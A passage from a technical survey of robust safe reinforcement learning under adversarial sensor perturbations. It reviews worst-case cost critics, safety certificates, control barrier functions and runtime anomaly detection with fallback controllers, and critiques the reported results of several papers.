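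Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) developed this kind of critic for reward in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Their method, WocaR-RL, learns from ordinary runs, so it needs no extra simulator steps for an attacker. On the Walker robot, it used about half as much training data as a leading adversarial training method and earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack.

To find $\Omega(s)$, both methods bound the policy network's output one layer at a time. If every reading can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, a first-layer unit that computes $w \cdot s + b$ can change by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ in either direction. For weights of 2 and −1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, that is 0.15. The bounds then pass through the remaining layers. Convex relaxation tightens them by replacing each unit's nonlinear activation function with straight lines above and below it and tracking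 how the units depend on the same readings.

The result is a range for each part of the action, such as a throttle between 0.2 and 0.8. A short gradient search then finds the worst action in the range. The range may include actions that no allowed observation would produce, which can only raise the estimated cost. TCRL requires this worst-case estimate, instead of the expected cost, to stay within the budget. In principle, this makes the policy keep a margin below the budget without an attacker during training.

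Despite the emphasis on linked perturbations, this critic allows any error within $\epsilon$ at every step, regardless of the previous error. To account for the link, it would need the previous perturbation as an input. If the critic is accurate, it also protects against ordinary attacks, but it may lead to more caution than linked attacks require.

### A minimum where a maximum belongs

TCRL defines worst-case cost with a maximum, but its printed training target for the network and its proof both use a minimum. The shorter conference version by Xu and colleagues has the same mismatch. WocaR-RL correctly uses a minimum because the worst case for reward is the lowest value, so TCRL may have copied the formula without changing the minimum to a maximum. TCRL's proof also still uses $R$, the symbol for reward.

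The difference matters if the code follows the printed formula. With a minimum, the critic estimates cost as if the attacker always chose the *least* costly action after the first step. In the delivery robot example, the estimated cost of switching the motor off at the gate would be 0.9 instead of 9, and the policy would wrongly appear to stay within a budget of 5. The convergence proof also holds for a minimum, so it would not reveal the mistake.

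TCRL also places two constraints on the sequence of rewards. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps. The other sorts recent rewards into bins and limits how fast the entropy of the resulting distribution may change. Xu and colleagues argue that attackers learn from past rewards and that these constraints make the rewards harder to model. However, the attacker in their experiments uses the critics, not past rewards, to choose perturbations, so the constraints can't work as described.

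### What TCRL achieved

The test attacker, called Worst-TC, looks for actions with low reward and high cost. These are average costs under its attack, with a budget of 5:

| Task | Undefended | Noise-trained | ADV-PPOL | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

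TCRL had the lowest cost on every task, but the gains are large only for the ball. A cost that cannot be negative can fall by at most 100%, but Xu and colleagues report reductions of up to 19,078% because they divided the difference by TCRL's cost instead of the baseline's. On Ball-Run, the undefended policy's cost was 155 times TCRL's, and adversarial training's was 19 times. On Car-Run, the reported 100% reduction relative to adversarial training is a drop from 0.36 to 0.18, or 50%. On Car-Circle, the undefended policy was already within budget, and its cost differed from TCRL's by much less than the variation between runs.

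Worst-TC is also a weak attack on the two car tasks. It gives more weight to lowering reward than to raising cost, and on Car-Run those goals conflict. The undefended car's reward fell from 814 to 684, so the attack probably slowed the car for much of the run. The maximum-cost attack raised the same policy's cost to 282, about nine times as much.

Under the maximum-cost attack, TCRL did worse than adversarial training on all four tasks:

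| Task | ADV-PPOL | TCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Adversarial training had an advantage here because it trained against this attack. But TCRL aims to stay within budget in the worst case, and its average cost was over 5 on three tasks. On every task, TCRL's cost was also higher under this attack than under Worst-TC, so Worst-TC was not its worst case either.

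The ablation study suggests that the cost critic helps and that the protection comes from the worst-case cost constraint, whichever formula the code uses. Without that constraint, the cost under Worst-TC rose from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run. Without the two reward constraints, the cost stayed below 3 on every task, but the reward fell by 8% to 29%.

Some of the rewards are hard to believe. Worst-TC is designed to lower reward, yet it raised TCRL's reward on all four tasks. On Car-Run, TCRL earned 900 under attack with almost no violations, while the undefended policy earned 882 and broke the limits for most of the run. A car that keeps to the speed limit should not cover more ground than one that is speeding. Xu and colleagues say that TCRL's cautious strategy becomes an advantage under attack, but this doesn't explain how its car could travel farther than a speeding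 one.

### Regret and beliefs about the true state

Smoothing is meant to make harmful changes of action rare, but it does not limit the damage when one happens. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports a highway driving test in which attacks on a policy with a smoothness-type defence changed its action in only 5% of attempts, yet its score fell from about 22 to 4. Attacks on one of the paper's own policies succeeded in 60% of attempts, but that policy still scored 20.

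Their method minimises regret, the difference between what a policy earns without an attacker and with one. Computing this exactly would mean considering every possible attacker, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step. If $z$ is the observation and $N(z)$ is the set of true states within $\epsilon$ of it, the step's regret is

$$R(z, a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s, a).$$

The policy learns to avoid situations where a small observation error could hide a much worse outcome. The same paper offers further evidence that training against one attacker may not protect a policy against others. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, random perturbations reduced the reward of an adversarially trained Hopper policy from 3,449 to 1,564, but reduced the regret-based policy's reward only from 3,473 to 3,415.

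In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) replace the set of possible true states with a belief, which assigns each state a probability. The policy learns to earn reward while keeping the value of the observed state close to the expected value under the belief. This is usually less cautious than planning for the worst state, but it depends on a good model of how the attacker chooses observations.

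Neither paper has a separate safety cost, but both methods could be adapted to use one. On Car-Run, the cost version of regret would be the highest cost of any true speed within $\epsilon$ of the reading, minus the cost at the reading. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is 0 at a reading of 1.44 but 1 at 1.47, because the true speed could be 1.52. The penalty would therefore start at 1.45 and create a margin equal to the largest possible error, which would also cover a constant bias of that size. Training with a speed limit of 1.45 would have much the same effect.

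With a uniform belief over true speeds between 1.42 and 1.52, the estimated chance of a violation would instead be 20%. The policy might accept that risk for the extra reward. But if an attacker always reports the speed as 0.05 too low, the actual chance is 100%.

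## Proving that a policy stays safe within a perturbation limit

A policy that withstands every attack in an experiment may still fail against an untested one. A certificate proves that, if its assumptions hold, no perturbation up to a stated size can cause a violation. Existing certificates cover short runs, simple systems or a learned substitute for the camera. None shows that a constrained policy like those trained on Car-Run stays within its cost budget for a whole run under attack.

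### Why a proof about reward is not enough

Take a policy that starts in state $s_0$ and runs for $K$ steps. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the observation at step $t$. The quantity of interest is the largest limit at which the policy is still safe:

$$\epsilon^* = \sup\left\{\epsilon : s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for all } t \leq K, \text{ whenever every } \|\delta_t\| \leq \epsilon\right\}.$$

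A certificate proves safety up to some $\epsilon$, but the true $\epsilon^*$ may be larger. A successful attack shows that $\epsilon^*$ is no larger than the limit the attack used, because one harmful sequence is enough to disprove safety at that limit.

Most certificates for reinforcement learning concern reward. *CROP* certifies that a policy's action in a given state will not change and that its total reward will not fall below some value. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also give lower bounds on expected reward. Such a bound would not prevent cost violations on Car-Run, where a guarantee of at least 500 reward would still hold for the attacked car that earned 625 while breaking the limits on 92% of its steps.

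*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a lower bound on a measure that gives extra weight to low-reward runs. The paper reports that some risk aversion during training raises the certified bound and too much lowers it. But the dangerous runs on Car-Run have high rewards, so this measure would not detect them either.

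One could apply the same mathematics to cost. These methods use smoothing, in which the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. A small perturbation is then hard to tell apart from the noise, which limits its effect on the outcome. If the smoothed policy exceeds its cost budget in a share $p$ of unattacked runs, then under attack

$$P(\text{over budget}) \leq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

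where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ limits the Euclidean size of all the run's perturbations together. With $p = 1\%$ and $\tau = \sigma = 0.1$, the bound is about 9%.

The guarantee is weak over a full episode because $\tau$ limits the total perturbation across all steps. A Car-Run episode has 200 steps with seven state readings each. Moving every reading by 0.05 gives a total perturbation of $0.05\sqrt{1400} \approx 1.87$, and at $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound is then practically 100%. Bringing it back to 9% would require $\sigma = 1.87$, which is more than the speed limit. Far smaller noise already made the undefended car exceed its budget.

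### Following every action an attacker can cause

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024; first released in 2022) certifies safety directly. Its driving policies take images as input, but safety depends on the true state, such as the distance to another car, and cannot be expressed as a simple rule on pixel values. Wu et al. therefore split each policy into a perception module, which predicts the state from the image, and a controller, which chooses an action from the predicted state. The perception module learns from true states that the simulator supplies during training.

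For a given $\epsilon$, the certification works as follows:

1. Start from a known state and the clean image that belongs to it.
2. Bound the states that the perception module could predict from any image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one.
3. List every action that the controller could take for a predicted state within those bounds.
4. Simulate each of these actions from the true state. Each one leads to a new true state, which becomes a branch of a tree.
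5. Repeat from every new state until the tree is $K$ steps deep.

If no branch contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe at this $\epsilon$. The procedure then raises $\epsilon$ until some branch becomes unsafe.

The proof works because the attacker can influence the world only through the policy's actions. The tree contains every action the attacker could cause, so every possible run under attack is a path in the tree. But the bounds may also include actions that no allowed image would cause, so an unsafe branch doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

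For example, suppose a car starts at a speed of 1.40 and must not exceed 1.50. Its controller adds 0.05 to the speed when the predicted speed is below 1.42, and otherwise holds the speed steady. If a perturbation can shift the prediction by up to 0.04, the attacker can make the car accelerate at 1.40 and again at 1.45. At 1.50, however, the prediction is at least 1.46, so the car holds its speed and stays safe. The attacker would have to shift the prediction by more than 0.08 to make the car accelerate a third time, to 1.55.

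A certificate that the action never changes would cover only much smaller errors here. At 1.40, an error of 0.02 can change the action, although the change only makes the car slower. The tree allows four times that error because it checks where each action leads. The horizon also matters, because the car needs three steps to break the limit and so is safe over two steps at any $\epsilon$.

### Bounding what the perception module predicts

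The second step needs a tool that covers infinitely many images at once. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik use one tool for each way of measuring a perturbation.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, they use a bound propagation program called α,β-CROWN. The simplest form of bound propagation passes a range of values through the network one layer at a time, ignoring how units depend on the same pixel. If one unit computes $x + 1$ and another computes $x$, their difference is always 1. But if $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, subtracting the two units' ranges only bounds the difference between 0.8 and 1.2.

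CROWN bounds each unit with straight lines in terms of its inputs. The difficult case is a ReLU unit, which outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the line $(z+1)/2$ is never below the output, and $\alpha z$ is never above it for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The program tunes these slopes to tighten the result. If the bounds are still too loose, it treats $z \geq 0$ and $z < 0$ as separate cases, because the unit is exactly linear in each. Each unit split this way can double the number of cases.

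Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the tradeoff between speed and precision on a simulated braking task in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. For a 20-step run, plain ranges took 0.13 seconds and left an uncertainty of 1.96 in the safety margin. A fast version of the line method took 1.9 seconds and reduced the uncertainty to 0.62, while the full backward version took 98 seconds and reduced it to 0.23.

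For the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the Euclidean size of the whole change to the image, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik use median smoothing. The perception module processes many copies of the image with different Gaussian noise, and the median of its predictions becomes the output. For any image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, this median lies between two percentiles of the predictions for noisy copies of the clean image:

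$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)} \leq \text{median} \leq q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the two are equal, they are the 16th and 84th.

Median smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it suits large networks. But the percentiles come from random samples, so each bound holds only with some level of confidence. A tree with 1,023 bounds needs about 99.999% confidence in each one for 99% confidence that all of them hold. The car also has to drive with the smoothed module, because the proof does not cover the original one.

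The two limits are hard to compare. In a 64-by-64 colour image, changing every value by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest visible step, gives an $\ell_2$ change of 0.43. An $\ell_2$ certificate would have to reach that size to cover it.

### How fast the tree grows

If two actions are possible at every step, the tree has $2^K$ paths after $K$ steps, or 1,024 for 10 steps and 1,048,576 for 20. If each path's bound took one second to compute, the 10-step tree would take 17 minutes and the 20-step tree 12 days. A full 200-step Car-Run episode would have about $10^{60}$ paths.

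Real trees can be much smaller, because at many steps every allowed image may lead to the same action. If the attacker can change the action at only one step in four, a 20-step tree has 32 paths. Paths that arrive at exactly the same state at the same step can also share a branch. The car in the example has at most four speeds, however many paths lead to them. For a vehicle with a continuous position and heading, exact matches are rare.

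Larger perturbations make the tree grow faster because they increase the number of different actions the policy could take at each step. A policy trained to react little to false observations is therefore easier to certify as well as harder to attack.

The tree method does not work for continuous actions, which most of the robots in the earlier experiments have. A throttle that can take any value between 0.2 and 0.8 gives infinitely many branches, and testing only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would prove nothing about the values in between.

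### What the driving experiments establish

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested the method in three simulated driving scenarios, with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They also tried two versions of adversarial training that use the split policy, with target perturbations of one to three brightness levels out of 255. The training improved certified safety while keeping reward high in the absence of attacks and state predictions accurate. The certified limits appear only in a graph, but the training targets give a sense of their scale. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel by about 25 levels, so a certificate on this scale would not cover an ordinary change in lighting.

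The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, including the behaviour of other traffic. With random dynamics, one action could lead to many next states.
- The simulator is correct, both in how the car moves and in the clean image it produces for each state.
- The true state is available during training and at the start of the certified run.
- The controller chooses from a limited number of actions.

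A certificate for one starting state doesn't cover a slightly different one, so certifying a whole region requires a method that tracks sets of states instead of single states.

### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states, usually a box, and computes a larger box that is certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later. It repeats this for $K$ steps and checks that no box contains an unsafe state. This works with continuous actions, because a single range can cover every throttle setting between 0.2 and 0.8. However, any overestimate carries over to the next step. If each step widens the box by 20%, the box is about 38 times as wide after 20 steps.

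Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies so that these boxes stay small. They train for safety over one step, then two, and so on, returning to states that came close to failing at earlier steps. If they cannot prove one controller safe from every starting state, they train others for the remaining regions.

| Task | Steps proved safe: PPO-Lagrangian | Steps proved safe: their method | Reward: PPO-Lagrangian | Reward: their method |
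|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 7 | 80 | 326 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 6 | 50 | 303 | 401 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 5 | 50 | 405 | 401 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 3 | 50 | 371 | 364 |
| 3D drone | 3 | 15 | 132 | 122 |

Only lane following shows a large loss of reward. A failed proof doesn't mean a policy is unsafe. With moving obstacles, the PPO-Lagrangian drone stayed safe for 500 steps from 99.6% of sampled starting states, but the verifier could not prove 50 steps of safety for any part of the starting region.

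These proofs assume that the controller sees the exact state, so they don't cover observation errors. One could include the errors by widening the controller's input by $\epsilon$ in each direction at every step. The same tools could bound the result, but the boxes would grow faster, and the proofs would probably hold only over shorter horizons.

### Replacing the camera with a learned model

For a camera-based policy, reachability analysis also needs a formula that turns a state into an image. No such formula exists for a real camera, so researchers train a neural network to produce the images.

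Geng and colleagues use a network that produces exactly one image per state, which keeps the boxes small. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which takes random inputs, left between 1.9 and 69 times as much uncertainty in the safety margin. They also divide the set of starting states in whichever way most changes the controller's actions. On CartPole, this reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time. But a single image per state cannot represent noise or changes in lighting, so these proofs do not cover image perturbations either.

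*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs that represent physical conditions, such as lighting. The proof covers every value in each input's range, even if the values change at every step. It therefore covers an attacker who controls the lighting within that range, which is closer to real visual changes than a limit on each pixel. It does not cover arbitrary changes to individual pixels.

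They tested the method on a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car estimates its distance from a 32-by-32 image and chooses how hard to brake 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells:

| Camera model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
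| Greyscale GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 6,536 greyscale cells proved safe, 3,774 were decided by working backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it. These include all 2,669 cells that the earlier method had proved safe. Following the car forwards decided 2,208 cells, most of the newly proved ones. In the colour test, all but three of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed.

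The complete greyscale result applies to the less realistic of the two camera models. On a standard measure of structural similarity to held-out images, where 1 is a perfect match, the greyscale GAN scored 0.449 and the colour model scored 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee that either model matches the camera it replaces, and both were trained on simulated images. A real image that the model cannot generate could therefore cause a collision even where the proof rules one out.

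Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. In 10 GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional perception network, whose average distance error was 0.38 metres. It proved only 10 cells safe with a larger attention-based network, whose error was 0.17 metres.

### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

Control barrier functions can guarantee safety without a time limit. A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller may choose only actions for which

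$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

For a speed limit of 1.5, one can use $h = 1.5 - v$. If the controller sets the acceleration $u$ directly, the condition becomes $u \leq \alpha(1.5 - v)$. When the speed reading $\hat v$ may be wrong by up to $e$, the controller has to allow for the highest possible true speed:

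$$u \leq \alpha\left(1.5 - \hat v - e\right).$$

With $e = 0.05$, the car must stop accelerating at a reading of 1.45. The rule works for random errors, constant biases and deliberate attacks, as long as they stay within $e$.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops this idea for general systems, where the required margin can also depend on the action. The condition is still convex, so a controller can quickly find the best permitted action at each step. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) continues the work on controllers with uncertain measurements.

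The guarantee requires accurate dynamics, a valid barrier function and a reliable value for $e$. The 2020 paper estimates the perception error from how densely the training data covers each region. This works for ordinary errors, but an attacker can choose an image unlike any in the data. Bound propagation could supply $e$ instead, since it bounds the predicted state for every image within $\epsilon$. This combination would handle continuous actions and avoid the tree, though a loose bound would make the car drive more slowly than necessary.

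### Statistical guarantees

Sampling takes much less computation than proof. If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the probability of a violation is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy with a 1% failure rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. The test requires no access to the network, but its result applies only to the conditions tested. A bound from runs with random sensor noise does not cover a deliberate attacker, nor does a bound from runs under one attack cover a stronger one.

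*SPoRt* (2025) extends a sampled guarantee to a system that differs from the one tested. If the tested system's violation probability is at most $p$, the bound for the changed system is

$$p' = p \prod_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ limits how much more likely the change can make any outcome of step $t$. If $p$ is 1% and each factor is 1.05, the bound is 2.7% after 20 steps and over 100% after 100. False observations would fit this scheme as a change in the policy's action probabilities, but only if those probabilities change very little.

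Conformal prediction measures a perception module's errors on held-out examples and uses a high percentile as the limit for future errors. With 99 examples, the 95th smallest error covers the next one with 95% probability, if the new example comes from the same source. Over 20 steps, a 5% risk at each step could add up to 100%, so the risk allowed at each step must be far smaller. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal methods to restrict an agent's actions, and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses barrier functions when measurements differ from the training data.

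The approaches differ in both the promise they make and the errors they cover:

| Approach | Guarantee | Observation errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing for reward | Minimum expected reward | Any, within a total for the whole run |
| Tree of actions | No unsafe state for $K$ steps from one start | Any, within $\epsilon$ at each step |
| Reachability with exact states | No unsafe state for $K$ steps from a region | None |
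| Reachability with a learned camera | No unsafe state for $K$ steps from a region | Only those in the camera model |
| Measurement-robust barrier | No unsafe state, without a time limit | Any, within a known error in the state |
| Sampled runs | Maximum probability of a violation | Only those like the ones sampled |

### Certifying a cost budget

Constrained policies are allowed to incur some cost, so a proof of no violations is a stricter standard than the budget. The proof must also cover enough of the run to be useful. If a certificate covers 15 steps of a 200-step run, a policy with a budget of 5 could still incur cost in the other 185.

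The tree method could certify that a policy stays within a cost budget by adding up the cost along each path and comparing the highest total with the budget. In the speed example, an error of 0.09 lets the attacker push the car to 1.55 after three steps, and it stays there. Over 10 steps, the worst path costs 8, which exceeds a budget of 5. The highest total is an upper limit on the cost of every run, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, only that the expected cost stays within its limit.

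For longer runs, the closest thing to a proof is the worst-case cost critic that Xu and colleagues train, but it is a neural network that only estimates the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound, but it is too loose to be useful.

On a task like Car-Run, it may be easier to prove that the car never breaks the limits than to bound how often it does. A barrier on speed and another on sideways position would keep the cost at zero for the whole run, if the errors in both readings have known bounds.

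## Detecting abnormal observations and switching to a cautious fallback

A robot can also check its observations while it runs and switch to a more cautious controller when they look wrong. This works well against large, sudden errors, and in simulated missions it prevented most of the violations that attacks on a single sensor would have caused. Small errors that always push in the same direction are harder to detect and dangerous for a policy that operates just inside a limit. The fallback also has to work without the faulty readings.

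At every control step, the system does the following:

1. It computes a score for how abnormal the latest observations are.
2. It compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the fallback policy chooses the action.
4. Once the scores look normal again, it decides whether to return control to the main policy.

### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller without guarantees normally runs the system, a simple trusted controller serves as backup, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement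 to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose backup controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from flying into the ground.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, in which the monitor switches once the system could, in one more step, leave the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. If a car can gain 0.02 in speed per step and the limit is 1.5, the monitor switches at 1.48.

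That rule assumes a correct speed reading. If the reading is 0.05 too low, the monitor switches at a true speed of 1.53, when the car is already over the limit. Switching at 1.43 instead would fix this, but it would sacrifice some speed even when the reading is correct. A detector is meant to avoid that loss by identifying wrong readings.

### What each score can miss

| Score | When it is high | What it can miss |
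|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | The observation is far from those seen in training | Wrong values that look ordinary |
| Reconstruction error | A network trained to compress and rebuild normal observations rebuilds this one badly | Abnormal observations that the network happens to rebuild well |
| Disagreement among models | Models trained on different samples of the data make different predictions | Mistakes that all the models share |
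| Prediction mismatch | The new observation differs from the one a model predicted | A constant bias after its first step, or a slow drift |
| Disagreement between sensors | Two sensors give incompatible values | Errors that affect both sensors |

A false reading can even look more normal than the true one. Suppose a car's speed readings in training averaged 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A true speed of 1.45 is 0.75 standard deviations from the average. If an attacker reports 1.40, the reading is only 0.5 standard deviations away, so its distance score is lower.

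A detector can use more information by checking observations against predictions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as abnormal if its probability given the previous state and action differs from that in training. This can catch a speed reading that jumps without any change in throttle, but it misses a constant bias that is already present. If the reading stays 0.05 too low while the car gains 0.01 per step, the model predicts 1.41 from a reading of 1.40, and the next reading is 1.41. Only the start of the bias causes a mismatch, and an attacker can avoid that by introducing the bias gradually.

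Task reward is a poor signal for detecting attacks because an attack can preserve or raise it, as on Car-Run. Counting violations doesn't help either if the count relies on the speed sensor under attack. For example, a car travelling at 1.53 isn't counted as a violation if the sensor reads 1.48.

### How eight detectors compared

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight state readings. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced each of nine faults into 20 runs, leaving up to 334 steps to detect it. Five of the faults affected only the observations. For each of these, the table gives the detector that best separated abnormal from normal steps. AUROC is the probability that an abnormal step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

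| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms per normal step when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Lost readings | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in values | Density of training data | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
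| Readings several steps old | Prediction mismatch | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |

Rolling statistics, such as the average, spread and slope of recent readings, can reveal jitter even when each reading is plausible on its own. Outdated readings are much harder to detect because they were all correct a moment earlier.

Prediction mismatch had the best average AUROC over all nine faults (0.874) but also the longest average delay (272 steps). Its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data, so it rarely gave a false alarm but often reacted very late. Rolling statistics had the shortest average delay (49 steps), but on Car-Run even that delay would allow up to 49 units of cost against a budget of 5.

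These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The faults may have been large. If the noise test used a severity setting of 0.8, as one of the dynamics tests appears to have done, the noise had a standard deviation of 80% of each reading's normal spread. Mittag and colleagues also added the observation faults to finished recordings, so the policy never acted on the false readings, and the test can't show whether an alarm would have come before a crash.

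Comparing steps within a single run can also mislead. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault, but only 0.539 when they compared the faulty steps with the same steps in a normal run. The detector's score rose late in every run, with or without a fault.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that leading detectors also failed on errors that are correlated over time, and introduces DEXTER, a detector that extracts features from the sequence of readings. *DEEDEE* (2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of features with two, which makes detection much faster.

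### False alarms and delay

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per step can be high over a run. If each normal step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Even with no fault or attack, a robot that stops permanently at the first alarm completes only 632 of the 1,000 steps on average, losing 37% of its working time.

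Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If a robot makes 10 decisions a second and moves at 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.75 metres during a five-step delay before the fallback begins to brake.

Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the detector flags each abnormal step with probability $q$, the average number of steps until $k$ consecutive alarms is

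$$\frac{1-q^k}{q^k(1-q)}.$$

The table shows how far the same robot would travel in that time:

| Alarms required in a row | Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps | Distance if $q = 0.8$ | Distance if $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.19 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.42 m | 0.90 m |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.71 m | 2.10 m |

Requiring two alarms in a row lowers the better detector's chance of switching to the fallback unnecessarily within 1,000 steps to 0.1% only if false alarms are independent. A patch of glare can cause several in succession. If half of all false alarms are immediately followed by another, the chance is about 22%.

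For small persistent errors, a cumulative sum can work better than counting alarms. It adds up how far each score exceeds its usual level plus some slack, and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. If the score is 0.02 above normal on every step and the slack is 0.01, the total reaches 0.1 after ten steps, even though no single score stands out. In the LunarLander tests, however, this method did no better than chance on average, and it wasn't the best detector even for gradual changes in the dynamics.

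### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

Conformal calibration sets the detection threshold from data and bounds the chance of missing a fault. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies it to a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, but its estimates become unreliable in heavy weather. Sinha and colleagues counted an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees as a fault, and used reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

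They recorded 100 calibration runs and noted the score at the first fault in each run that had one. Suppose there are 99 such scores and the tolerance $\delta$ is 5%. The alarm then sounds once the score passes roughly the fifth lowest of them. For $n$ recorded faults, the bound is

$$P(\text{missed fault}) \leq \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the recorded faults and those that occur in use. With 99 recorded faults and no such difference, the bound is 6%. The method uses only one score from each run, so it remains valid even though scores within a run are related.

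In 900 test runs, the missed faults stayed within the bound, and there were almost no false alarms at a 5% tolerance. At a 10% tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have failed.

The bound limits missed faults but not false alarms. To limit false alarms to about 5% of normal runs, one could record the highest score in each normal run and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.

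Both guarantees weaken if conditions change after calibration. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0.2, the bound on missed faults rises by 20 percentage points. An attacker can choose errors unlike any in the recordings, which can push the bound above 100%.

Adding the fallback also changes which situations the robot encounters. Sinha and colleagues therefore recorded their calibration runs with the fallback in place, triggering it with the true perception error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does not calibrate under the conditions of use. It suggests collecting new data with the safety system running and recalibrating, but leaves this for later work.

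### A fallback that can do without the faulty sensor

The simplest response to a suspicious observation is to skip it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that this suits tasks that do not require an action for every observation. Skipping does not suit driving, because a moving car always needs a control action.

A fallback that reads the same faulty sensor may repeat the main policy's mistake. A cautious driver who aims for a speed of 1.3 instead of 1.5 is still safe if the speedometer reads 0.05 too low, but not if it is stuck at zero. Sinha and colleagues require a fallback that uses only measurements they assume will remain accurate. Their aircraft needs its camera to follow the runway but can brake to a stop without it.

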